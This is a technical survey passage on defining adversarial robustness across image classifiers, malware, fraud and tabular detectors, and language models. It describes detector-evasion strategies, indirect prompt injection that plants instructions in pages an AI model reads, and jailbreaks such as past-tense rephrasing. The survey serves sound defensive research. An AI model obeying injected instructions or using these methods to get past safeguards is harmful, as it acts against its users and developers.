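The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with dimension, but a short rule can reject nearly all of them. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such rule. It gives an input the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise abstains. The distance is measured between features, which are a network's internal outputs. The attacker may move an input's features any distance, but only along a random direction.

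A classifier that must always answer loses this game. It divides the whole feature space among its labels, so at least one label fills at most half of a very large ball. For nearly every input with that label, moving in a random direction leads to a different label with probability at least close to one half.

High dimension helps a defender who can abstain, because a random line rarely passes near any particular point. If there are 100 features and 50,000 training examples, and τ is half the distance from the input to the nearest example of another class, the attacker's chance of success is below one in 10^25. This result depends entirely on the direction being random, because an attacker who could choose the direction would move straight toward an example of another class.

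The rule must also accept new clean inputs, so it needs training examples within τ of most of them. The number of examples required again grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. A larger τ reduces abstentions but makes attacks easier. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in a simpler two-class model, this kind of trade-off exists however the designer chooses the abstention region.

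For photographs, an abstention rule needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A network's own confidence is a poor guide, because undefended networks are confident across huge regions of input space that contain no natural images. Researchers have therefore built separate detectors that score each input's familiarity and reject inputs that score below a threshold. Attackers can target this score like any other output, raising it so the system accepts a strange input or lowering it so the system rejects an ordinary one.

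Detectors have performed poorly under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors, found that many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. *RODEO* (2025) reports a detector whose score fell from 86.5% on clean data to 0.3% under attack. RODEO's own method scored 83.7% on clean data and 63.5% under attack, which is a large improvement but still lets many attacks succeed.

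*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, May 2026) still described the best detectors as highly susceptible to attack. Its method scores many noisy copies of an input, takes the median, and gives a bonus to familiar-looking inputs whose scores vary little. The method resists attacks in both directions better than earlier ones, but the noise level trades accuracy on clean inputs against accuracy under attack. Detection is difficult even without an attacker. Using the median score alone, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted an average of 54% of images from six other datasets.

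## Definitions built on what an attacker can do and what it costs

An attacker who disguises a malicious program to evade a detector has to keep it working, but the new version doesn't need to resemble the old one, because nobody will look at its bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) therefore ignores the size of a change and defines robustness by the edits available to the attacker. Other definitions assign a cost to each change or count the edits.

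### Feature space and problem space

Most malware detectors first use a feature mapping φ to turn a program z into a list of numbers, x = φ(z). For an Android app, one number might be 1 if the app requests permission to send text messages and 0 if it doesn't. Feature space is the set of lists a model can take as input, and problem space is the set of things an attacker can edit, such as programs, documents or transactions.

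For photographs, the difference between changing an object and changing its list of features hardly matters, because anyone can turn a list of pixel values back into a picture. For programs it matters more, because many different programs can share one feature list, and some lists match no working program. An attack that succeeds on the list may therefore be impossible to carry out with a real program.

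Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set four conditions for a real attack. If a sequence of edits T turns an object z into T(z), then T(z) is in the allowed set only if it meets all four.

| Condition | Formal statement | Example for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | T uses only edits from a stated set | The attacker can add code but not remove it |
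| Preserved function | z and T(z) give the same result on every test in a chosen suite | The same input produces the same output |
| Plausibility | T(z) passes every check of whether it looks genuine | An analyst finds nothing odd in the code |
| Survival of preprocessing | A(T(z)) = T(z) for every clean-up step A | A tool that deletes unused code changes nothing |

The second condition uses tests because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. If the tests cover what makes the program malicious, its true label stays the same. The prediction-change, corrupted-instance and error-region definitions then agree on every program that the detector originally caught.

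Real edits also have side effects. A new function call needs parameters and imports, which may alter other features. An attacker who aims for the feature list x + δ ends up with x + δ + η, where η contains the side effects and is hard to predict. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the matching constraints, so a certificate for every feature change those constraints permit also covers every real attack. To prove the converse, that an attack in feature space implies a real one, they also assume that the attacker can produce all of those feature changes. Without that assumption, a successful attack on the feature list may be impossible to carry out in practice.

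Attacks can still succeed under the four conditions. In experiments using about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added code to malicious apps and evaded both a standard detector and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests Android detectors on altered feature lists, which can have up to 1,461,078 entries, and separately on altered apps.

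*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of space matters. Its certificate covers an L-2 ball around a program's list of 2,381 features, but the attack it considers rewrites the program itself. An undefended detector still caught 99.80% of real programs rewritten with an automatic tool. Its detection rate fell to 84% only after the researchers also disturbed 40% of the feature groups directly, which may produce lists that match no program.

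The certificate itself is doubtful because its formula comes from randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise in every coordinate, whereas Giri and colleagues add noise to only a tenth of the features that each copy keeps. Any given feature keeps its exact value in about 72% of the copies. If the base classifier depends on that one feature, a tiny change in its value can reverse the vote.

### When additions cannot help the attacker

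Gimenez and colleagues write P ≼ P′ if the attacker can turn program P into P′. A detector with score f and threshold τ is robust if, for all such pairs,

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

The definition sets no limit on the size or number of edits. It protects only against edits that make a malicious program look harmless, so an attacker may still make a harmless program look malicious.

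One way to meet the definition is to combine features that no available edit can lower with a monotone score, meaning one that never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 such features for Windows programs, including the number of sections and of imported functions, whereas standard feature sets have several thousand.

They also proved a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably processed features. This doesn't help anyone find a robust detector, because the robust detector's own output is already such a feature.

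An addition-only rule protects a detector only if its errors lie in the direction that the attacker can't move. In the 10,000-bit strings used earlier, let each 1 stand for a feature that a program has, and let the attacker only turn 0s into 1s. If the detector misses the 1% of programs with the fewest features (4,884 or fewer), adding features never turns a detected program into a missed one. If it misses the 1% with the most (5,116 or more), 116 additions are enough to hide a typical program. An attacker who could also remove features could reach either error region equally easily.

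Free insertion makes many detectors easier to evade. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that linear detectors and standard neural networks begin by adding up a contribution from each feature. Ordinary-looking additions can then outweigh evidence of malice that is still present, as researchers showed for spam filters more than twenty years ago. Every item an attacker can insert acts as another dimension, and their number may be unlimited. Features measured as proportions are also vulnerable, because if added content doubles a file's length, the original bytes count for half as much in every proportion.

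Herzog and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum. Their detector, MalSets, turns each text string extracted from an app into a list of numbers, takes the largest value in each position across all the lists, and passes the result to a monotone classifier. Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the final score cannot fall. This guarantee holds regardless of how many strings are added or how many possible strings there are.

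In the data used to evaluate MalSets, which cover 224,965 apps over four years, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year. MalSets processes strings with a general text encoder, so it can use new strings that a fixed vocabulary would ignore.

The drawback of monotonicity is that harmless content can never count in an app's favour. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector whose detection rate fell by about 13%. They report that MalSets avoids most of this loss, and that none of five families of attack, all of which only add content, evaded it. Attackers can also feasibly remove or obfuscate code, but they exclude this from their threat model.

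Substitution needs a different remedy. If an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls and the second's rises, but their total stays the same. ERDALT, a second method from Gimenez and colleagues, learns combinations of features like this total from examples of attacks. Its guarantee holds only if those examples include every feature change that the attacker's edits can cause.

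### Prices and profits

An attacker who can make a change may still find that it isn't worth the money. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning x into x′ and g(x) the attacker's gain if the altered input gets through. They mostly assume that the changes don't affect the gain. For an attacker who wants a profit of at least τ, the allowed set is

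$$A(x) = \{x' \in F(x) : c(x,x') \le g(x) - \tau\},$$

where F(x) contains the changes that the attacker can carry out. With τ = 0, this is every change that costs no more than the attacker gains. Unlike a distance, the cost may differ between raising a number and lowering it.

In their fraud example, an attacker can change three features of a card payment. Switching the type of device costs $0.10, using another email domain costs $0.20, and obtaining another type of card costs $20. The attacker gains the amount of the payment. An L-2 distance can be computed by coding each feature as a row of 0s with a single 1 marking its value, so that each change alters two entries.

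| Change | Cost | L-2 distance | Worthwhile for $15 | Worthwhile for $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | 1.41 | yes | yes |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 1.41 | yes | yes |
| Device and email domain | $0.30 | 2.00 | yes | yes |
| Card type | $20.00 | 1.41 | no | yes |
| All three | $20.30 | 2.45 | no | yes |

No L-2 ball matches the answers for a $15 payment, because any radius large enough to include the 30-cent change to device and email also includes the $20 card. The cost ball separates them because it is an L-1 ball with a weight on each feature. Unlike an L-2 ball, it also grows with the size of the payment.

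Prices partly take over the role of dimension. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of numerical features, with weight a_i on feature i, and one unit of change in that feature costs w_i. A budget B can then shift the score by at most

$$B\,\max_i \frac{|a_i|}{w_i},$$

however many features there are. The greatest danger is one influential feature that is cheap to change. Features such as device type work differently, because each can change only once, so many cheap ones add up. For more complicated classifiers, a cost ball with equal prices is an ordinary L-1 ball and has the same concentration problem when the data fill the space.

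Kireev and colleagues found that undefended models did badly. Against one neural network for fraud detection, they turned almost every test example into a successful attack, with an average profit of $125. A very simple defence is to delete every feature the attacker can change. This leaves no attack within the threat model, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the task.

| Task | All features | Changeable features deleted | Guessing |
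|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home-loan default | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

A more elaborate defense isn't worthwhile for the Twitter data. Kireev and colleagues used adversarial training for the other two tasks. Training with one fixed budget worked on fraud until attackers spent more than that budget. On home loans, it sometimes raised the profit of attackers who adjusted their spending to the size of the loan. Training with a separate budget for each example, based on the attacker's possible gain, helped against both kinds of attacker.

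A defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that is robust when attacks are cheap is also robust when they are more expensive. But if costs fall below that bound, the guarantee no longer covers every profitable change. Kireev and colleagues say their main limitation is that they rely on correct estimates of cost, budget and gain.

### Rows that have to make sense

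The values in a row of tabular data often constrain one another. For example, a web address must be at least as long as the host name inside it. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines such rules with an L-2 limit. An attack succeeds only if the altered row obeys every rule, stays within the limit and is misclassified. The table gives results for TabTransformer, one of the paper's five network designs.

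| Data | Features | Rules | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 28 | 9 | 69.5% | 7.9% | 70.3% |
| Phishing links | 63 | 14 | 93.6% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| Intensive-care survival | 186 | 31 | 75.5% | 45.9% | 65.1% |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The number of features is a poor predictor of vulnerability, since the two datasets with the fewest features were the easiest to attack. The rules don't guarantee safety either. On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, another network design fell from 96.0% to 0.0% under attack.

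How much a rule restricts the attacker depends on its form. An equation, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, removes one direction in which the attacker can move. An inequality, such as the rule about host names, usually leaves every direction open and only limits how far the attacker can go. Features that no outsider can alter remove more directions. In the botnet data, the attacker can change 432 of the 756 features.

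The malware result may overstate robustness. Most of the 24,222 features appear in every rule, which makes valid attacks hard to find, and the benchmark counts a failed search as a correct answer. The features also include the proportion of each byte value, which Gimenez and colleagues regard as fragile because added content shifts it. The L-2 limit excludes large shifts, but an attacker who can add content freely could make them.

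Simonetto and colleagues found that models look more robust than they are when the attack used to test them ignores the rules for valid rows. Such an attack has more options, but it can produce invalid rows, which the benchmark counts as failed attacks.

### Counting edits to a sequence

Some detectors take a program's raw bytes. L-p norms suit these badly, because they compare only sequences of equal length, and one byte inserted at the start moves all the others. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify it with a form of randomised smoothing that only deletes:

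1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte independently with probability p.
2. Let the base classifier label each shortened copy, and take a majority vote.
3. If an attacker makes r edits, there is a probability of at least p^r that the random deletions remove every trace of them. The copies of the original and edited files are then identical.
4. A label with vote share μ therefore keeps a share of at least μ − 1 + p^r. It still has at least half the vote as long as

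$$r \le \frac{\ln(3/2 - \mu)}{\ln p}.$$

File length doesn't appear in this formula, but it affects how much deletion the classifier can tolerate. The table gives results on one collection of Windows programs.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 0.03% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 0.06% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 0.23% |

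Surprisingly, a detector can work with only one byte in 200. The results were worse on a second collection, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%. Small certificates can still be relevant. When Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules like those analysts use, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only about 0.69/(1 − p) edits. To certify a share s of a file, the classifier must therefore work from about 0.69/s bytes, whatever the file's length. A share of 0.06% leaves it about 1,200 bytes, and a share of 1% leaves it 69. The number of bytes the classifier needs limits the certificate, so long files with repeated evidence are easier to protect.

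*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applies this fact to text by deleting a larger share of the words in longer inputs, so that the expected number remaining stays roughly constant. This makes the proof harder, because an edit can change the input's length and therefore the deletion rate. Across four tasks, including spam detection, the average certified radius rose by more than 50%, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most two points.

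Insertions are harder to certify than deletions. Suppose p is 99.5% and the vote share μ is 99.9%. If the attacker can only insert bytes, the random deletions remove all r inserted bytes with probability p^r. The vote is then unchanged, so the new share is at least μp^r, which certifies 138 insertions. If the attacker can only delete bytes, the same argument applies to the losing label and certifies 1,239 deletions. A higher vote share would increase the number of certified deletions but barely change the number of certified insertions.

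This is unfortunate because insertion is often the attacker's easiest move. Huang and colleagues consider edit distance a reasonable proxy for the attacker's effort when an attack makes many small local edits. It's a poor one when a single step adds a large block of unused content, which counts as thousands of edits but takes almost no effort. In tests of six published attacks with no limit on edits, four went well beyond the certified distance. The smoothed detector still had the lower attack success rate against four of the six, but it had no guarantee beyond the certified distance.

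### Are discrete inputs safer?

Discrete inputs aren't safer than images just because an attacker cannot change a byte or a yes-or-no feature by a tiny amount. The product-space theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues shows that changing about 3√n of an input's n independent parts is enough to raise an error rate from 1% to 99%. That is about 1,500 bytes in a file of 250,000, or 3,700 entries (0.25%) in an Android feature list of maximum length. The result also applies to edit distance, because every sequence that k substitutions can produce is within k edits of the original.

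Limiting the attacker to efficient computation offers little protection in this setting. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether efficient attacks exist when the error rate is very low. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) resolved much of that question by giving polynomial-time attacks for any error rate that shrinks no faster than a fixed inverse power of n.

However, the theorem requires the parts of an input to be independent, and in real programs and tables they aren't. The bytes of one machine instruction depend on one another, an app that sends text messages also requests permission to do so, and a loan's monthly payment follows from its size, term and interest rate. Strong dependence can remove concentration. For example, if all n parts repeat a single coin toss, the only natural inputs are all 0s and all 1s. If a classifier errs only on all 1s, an attacker starting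 from all 0s must change all n parts to cause an error.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can give any part of the input any value, which the rules of a table or an addition-only threat model forbid. The proof that errors must lie nearby therefore does not apply to real data of this kind, though there may still be errors nearby. The apps that Pierazzi and colleagues altered had strongly dependent features, and additions alone evaded both detectors.

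## How the definitions compare for security use

Research on malware and fraud usually starts from an attacker with known limits, whereas research on images has mostly started from the norm ball and then looked for an attacker to match. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that more than fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by up to ε in some norm. They argued that these rules correspond to no specific security problem.

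### Five kinds of allowed input

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they may submit.

| Allowed input | Starting input | What the result must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Given | Look identical to the original | None found |
| Content-preserving | Given | Keep the original's content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious | Free choice | Look like a real input | A disguise worn in front of guards |
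| Content-constrained | Free choice | Carry a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | Free choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A small norm ball is closest to the first row. Attackers may benefit from a change that is hard to notice, because it gives them deniability or lets them use the attack for longer. But Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service where an attack had to be indistinguishable to work. An attacker who cannot make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input.

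Papers often give the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Someone who wants to cause a crash could cover the sign or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with about 5.2% for the standard network described earlier. The attacker therefore needs about 8 attempts on average against the adversarially trained network and about 19 against the standard one.

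Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear and whether they stay inside the ball. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defended network is better than the standard one only when norm-ball attacks make up more than 14% of inputs. Goodfellow gives a threshold of 7.1% for one ImageNet defence. Both thresholds could be too low, because a stronger attack might reduce the defended networks' accuracy further.

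Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagrees with part of it in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. For example, the one-step gradient attack can reach only a set of points with zero volume, yet it nearly always finds an error in an undefended network.

### The case for the norm ball

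Goodfellow calls the norm ball "a toy game" and says it does not model real security. He compares it to the fruit fly in biology, which is useful for basic research because it is simple. The game is still very hard for a defender to win. Goodfellow says a practical benchmark for more realistic attacks would be one of the field's most valuable contributions.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describing norm-ball robustness as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. The rule that enlarging the set of allowed inputs never makes a model safer supports this, but only if the attacker can use every point in the ball. Someone who uploads a digital image can set every pixel and so meets this condition. A malware author does not, because many points near a program's feature list correspond to no working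 program. A malware detector could resist every possible addition of code and still fail a norm-ball test because the test includes removals that the attacker cannot make.

Researchers also hoped that solutions to the toy game would carry over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues respond that the best defences mostly optimise the norm-ball score directly, and that the resulting robustness does not seem to generalise. Later evidence is mixed, because norm-ball training gives considerable protection against some other changes and almost none against others, such as rotations.

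Even norm-ball robustness has been hard to measure. By 2018, three studies had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers reported. One warning sign is a defence scoring better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The more powerful attacker can always copy the weaker one, so such a result means the attack missed errors that exist.

### What real attackers do

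Most research attacks on neural networks use gradients, which describe how the model's loss responds to each input value. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a smaller group that the researchers studied closely, attackers had used techniques known for decades, such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

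This sample contained only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it could not reveal attacks that the detector confidently accepted. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their explanation is that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries to the detector and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Counting queries therefore leaves out other resources, including people's time. By the same reasoning, attackers would use optimised attacks if software made them as easy as cropping a logo.

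In a larger study with similar findings, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages that imitated 270 brands. The detectors performed much worse than they had on the curated datasets in their original papers. Attackers had removed logos, recoloured them or changed their lettering, and some had removed the login form that a detector looks for. These changes are few, but they alter pixel values by large amounts, so they fall outside the usual L-infinity ball. Small optimised changes that Ji and colleagues made to logos also defeated several detectors. The detectors therefore do have the weakness that norm-ball robustness measures, even if phishers have had little need to exploit it.

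Attackers can also search for adversarial inputs without gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detectors rarely have the access that gradient attacks need. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could follow a similar strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. Evidence that attackers avoid gradients therefore helps show what they know, but reveals little about which inputs they can submit.

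### How official guidance defines the threat

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It defines an evasion attack as one that modifies an input to a deployed model so that the prediction changes to one the attacker wants. It describes the modified input as similar to the original, for example under some distance, and the change as often minimal. This is close to a prediction-change definition with a flexible allowed set, since the guide prescribes no norm or radius. The guide adds that attacks in cybersecurity must respect the constraints of the application.

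The real cases in the guide look very different from norm-ball attacks. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

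Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification the most promising defences against evasion. Researchers have developed all three mainly for bounded numerical changes, which do not describe a mask or a wig. The guide gives security teams a good vocabulary for stating a threat, but they cannot learn from its list of defences how to stop the attacks it reports.

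For generative AI, the guide replaces evasion with two categories. In direct prompting, the attacker is the person who writes to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else.

### A pirated boxing match

A pirate who streams a pay-per-view match has to get it past an automated matching system while keeping it watchable. Viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. The content-preserving definition fits this attacker exactly, but there is no formula for deciding whether a stream is still watchable. The best practical substitute is a list of changes, each with a few parameters, applied separately and in combination. Gilmer and colleagues suggest reserving some families of changes for testing only.

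A perceptual distance is misleading here because it covers changes that people overlook, while the pirate's viewers accept changes they can plainly see. Robustness within a norm ball is a useful minimum requirement, but meeting it is little evidence of security. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity changes. Altering only the background around each digit reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. Training on a larger norm ball would not solve the problem, because any ball large enough to contain these changes would also contain other digits.

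Protection against most changes is more useful in this case than it is against most attackers, because a platform can limit attempts by banning accounts that get caught. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% with five attempts and 50% with 69.

### A malware author

A malware author needs a program that works and can write one from scratch. Definitions based on available edits fit this attacker best, because they allow large changes and require the program to keep its function. But they usually start from an existing program, and Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would only modify a randomly chosen one. A complete test would also include new programs and count as an error any malicious program that the detector labels harmless.

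A norm ball around a feature list is misleading because it excludes extensive rewrites that work. Edit distance has the same problem when an attacker adds a large block of code. The definition is more useful if it also includes how much effort or money an attack takes, because a detector that makes mistakes can still deter attackers if it relies on features that are hard or expensive to change.

### A disguised face

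The right definition for a disguised face depends on who is watching. Suppose guards and cameras protect a building from a group of banned people whose faces the guards do not know. A banned person can use any disguise that looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Norm balls and perceptual distances are both misleading here because they measure the change from an original image that neither the guards nor the cameras have seen. The attacker also controls makeup and hair, not individual pixels.

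The unrestricted definition fits better if the set of valid inputs contains every face that would not arouse suspicion. The system could abstain by asking a guard to check the person's identity. An average over random people would still understate the risk, because the group needs only one member to get in. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of finding a disguise that works, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

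Impersonation is harder, because the system must mistake the attacker for a particular person with access. If a guard also compares the faces, the disguise has to fool both the guard and the software, so the attacker would prefer a good prosthetic mask to a pattern that fools only the software. Nobody is watching when the attacker tries to unlock a stolen phone, so the attacker can show the camera anything. If the phone also measures depth and heat, the attacker has fewer options, but the phone's image classifier is no more robust.

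### Hostile text read by a language model

Suppose a language model reads web pages or emails for a user and can also take actions, such as sending messages. An attacker who controls one of those pages can write instructions in it. Edit distance is misleading here because there is no original page to stay close to. Requiring the text to read naturally is also misleading, since the user may never see it.

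A better definition starts from actions. Let u be the user's request, t the text that the attacker controls and G(u) the set of actions that the request authorises. An attack succeeds if

$$\text{action}(u,t) \notin G(u).$$

The allowed set contains every text the attacker can get the model to read. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of such attacks is often clear and that researchers can measure success directly, for instance by checking whether the system sent an unauthorised email. Measuring success this way requires a realistic test environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to extend.

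The definition also allows a simple guarantee that no text, however long or clever, can make a system send email if the system has no means of sending it. Removing an action this way makes the system less useful and does not protect the actions that remain. If the user asks for a reply to an email, the attacker may still influence its contents.

### Why language models have no accepted allowed set

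Other attackers write to the model themselves and try to obtain output that its developer prohibits, which is known as jailbreaking. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, start from a general definition of robustness at an input x:

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{x' \in C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

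Here f is the model, C(x) is the allowed set and d_out measures how different two outputs are. For an image classifier, C(x) can be a norm ball, and d_out is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.

Neither choice has a good equivalent for a language model. One added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A limit on edit distance therefore can't ensure that the correct response stays the same. Researchers usually let C(x) contain every possible text, but then δ* loses its purpose, because any useful model gives very different answers to different questions.

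Rando and colleagues give a deeper reason for the difference, which is that an attacker seeking harmful output doesn't have to preserve anything about the input. An attack on an image classifier has to preserve what the image shows, because the right label depends on it, but harmful output is unacceptable whatever the input was. The question is then whether any text x′ makes the model produce something in a forbidden set H. Some researchers think this makes the problem simpler than image classification, because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour.

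The requirement is very hard to meet because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10^470 texts that are 100 tokens long, and attackers can write much longer ones. Some attackers can also retrain a model whose weights are public, and limits on inputs don't cover that.

The forbidden set H is also hard to define, because people disagree about what is harmful and developers have different policies. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some tests count copied text as a security failure, although some models have no rule against it even in ordinary use. An attack can also succeed trivially, for example by asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker has supplied.

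### What this does to measurement

Without a clear H, researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence could filter its outputs with the same judge and get a perfect score, however poorly the judge recognises harm. A model that refuses every request would also score perfectly, so a test has to measure usefulness too, just as the bird-or-bicycle contest set a minimum for coverage.

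A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot improve a prompt through tiny adjustments. In early 2025, people still found jailbreaks that automated methods missed. Schwinn and colleagues cite work that reached nearly 100% success by combining human-written prompts with automated search.

The same weakness removes a standard check on experiments with language models. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by substituting a different picture, so an unlimited attack that fails must contain a mistake. Unlimited attacks on language models often fail unless people put a lot of effort into them, so a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor. Companies also change their models and filters without notice, which can make a test impossible to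 repeat.

Schwinn and colleagues propose narrower tasks, such as making a model produce slurs, which software can detect easily. Another task uses a model trained to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input. A successful attack is then known to exist, so any failure to find it is due to the search method. This restores the missing check, but it measures how good attacks are and does not show that a deployed model is safe.

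Narrow tasks face a similar objection to norm balls, which is that researchers could make progress on a toy problem while real attacks continue to work. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people, not automated searches, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could bypass the safeguards of most leading models. Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they study real vulnerabilities or aim at scientific understanding. A demonstrated attack can be valuable for studying real vulnerabilities even if nobody can define harm precisely, but scientific understanding needs a formal problem.

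Defenders of a language model can also use a separate system to read its answers and block any that appear harmful. Image classifiers lack this option because nothing in a wrong label shows that it is wrong. These output filters have performed well in tests, but they also make errors that an attacker can search for.

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Attacker it fits | Can researchers check success without people? | Certificates | Dimension it depends on | What it leaves unprotected |
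|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Someone who can set every pixel but only slightly | Yes, if the label stays constant | Yes, but L-infinity radii from smoothing shrink as 1/√d | Ambient, unless the data are localised | Shifts, crops, new inputs |
| Error-region condition | Anyone whose changes can alter the true label | No | Where the label is constant | That of the allowed set used with it | Inputs outside that set |
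| Wasserstein ball | Someone who moves light a short way | Yes, if the label stays constant | Yes, with small radii | Number of pixels, through the noise a classifier tolerates | Overall brightening, large shifts |
| Perceptual distance | Someone who must avoid notice by a person who knows the original | Only with a stand-in such as LPIPS | For LipSim's image comparisons | Ambient, through the small L-2 balls inside it | Visible changes that keep the content |
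| A few parameters or a latent code | A pirate who crops or recolours | Yes, if every setting keeps the label | Yes, for simple changes | Number of parameters or length of the code | Unlisted changes and combinations |
| Most changes | Accidents, or a few random attempts | Yes, by sampling | A statistical limit on the failure rate | None for testing; ambient for the distance to an error | Rare changes that a search can find |
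| Learning with tolerance | As for the norm ball | As for the norm ball | A limit on average risk only | Ambient, through the number of examples | As for the norm ball |
| Radius that follows the data | As for the norm ball, with uneven gaps between classes | Yes, using the nearest data point | Proofs for idealised data | Intrinsic, for nearest neighbour | Inputs whose nearest data point shows something else |
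| Unrestricted inputs with abstention | Someone in disguise | No | Limits on error rates only | VC dimension of the rules considered | Attacks that force the system to abstain |
| Available edits | A malware author | Partly, with a suite of tests | Yes, for monotone detectors | None for monotone detectors | Edits missing from the list |
| Cost and profit | A fraudster | Yes, given correct prices | A simple limit for linear scores | Prices more than the number of features | Attackers with lower costs |
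| Edit distance | Someone who makes many small edits | Yes, if the edits keep the label | Yes | Number of bytes the classifier needs | Large inserted blocks |
| No harmful output | A user who tries to jailbreak a model | Not reliably | None for unlimited text | Length of the text | Harm that the judge misses |
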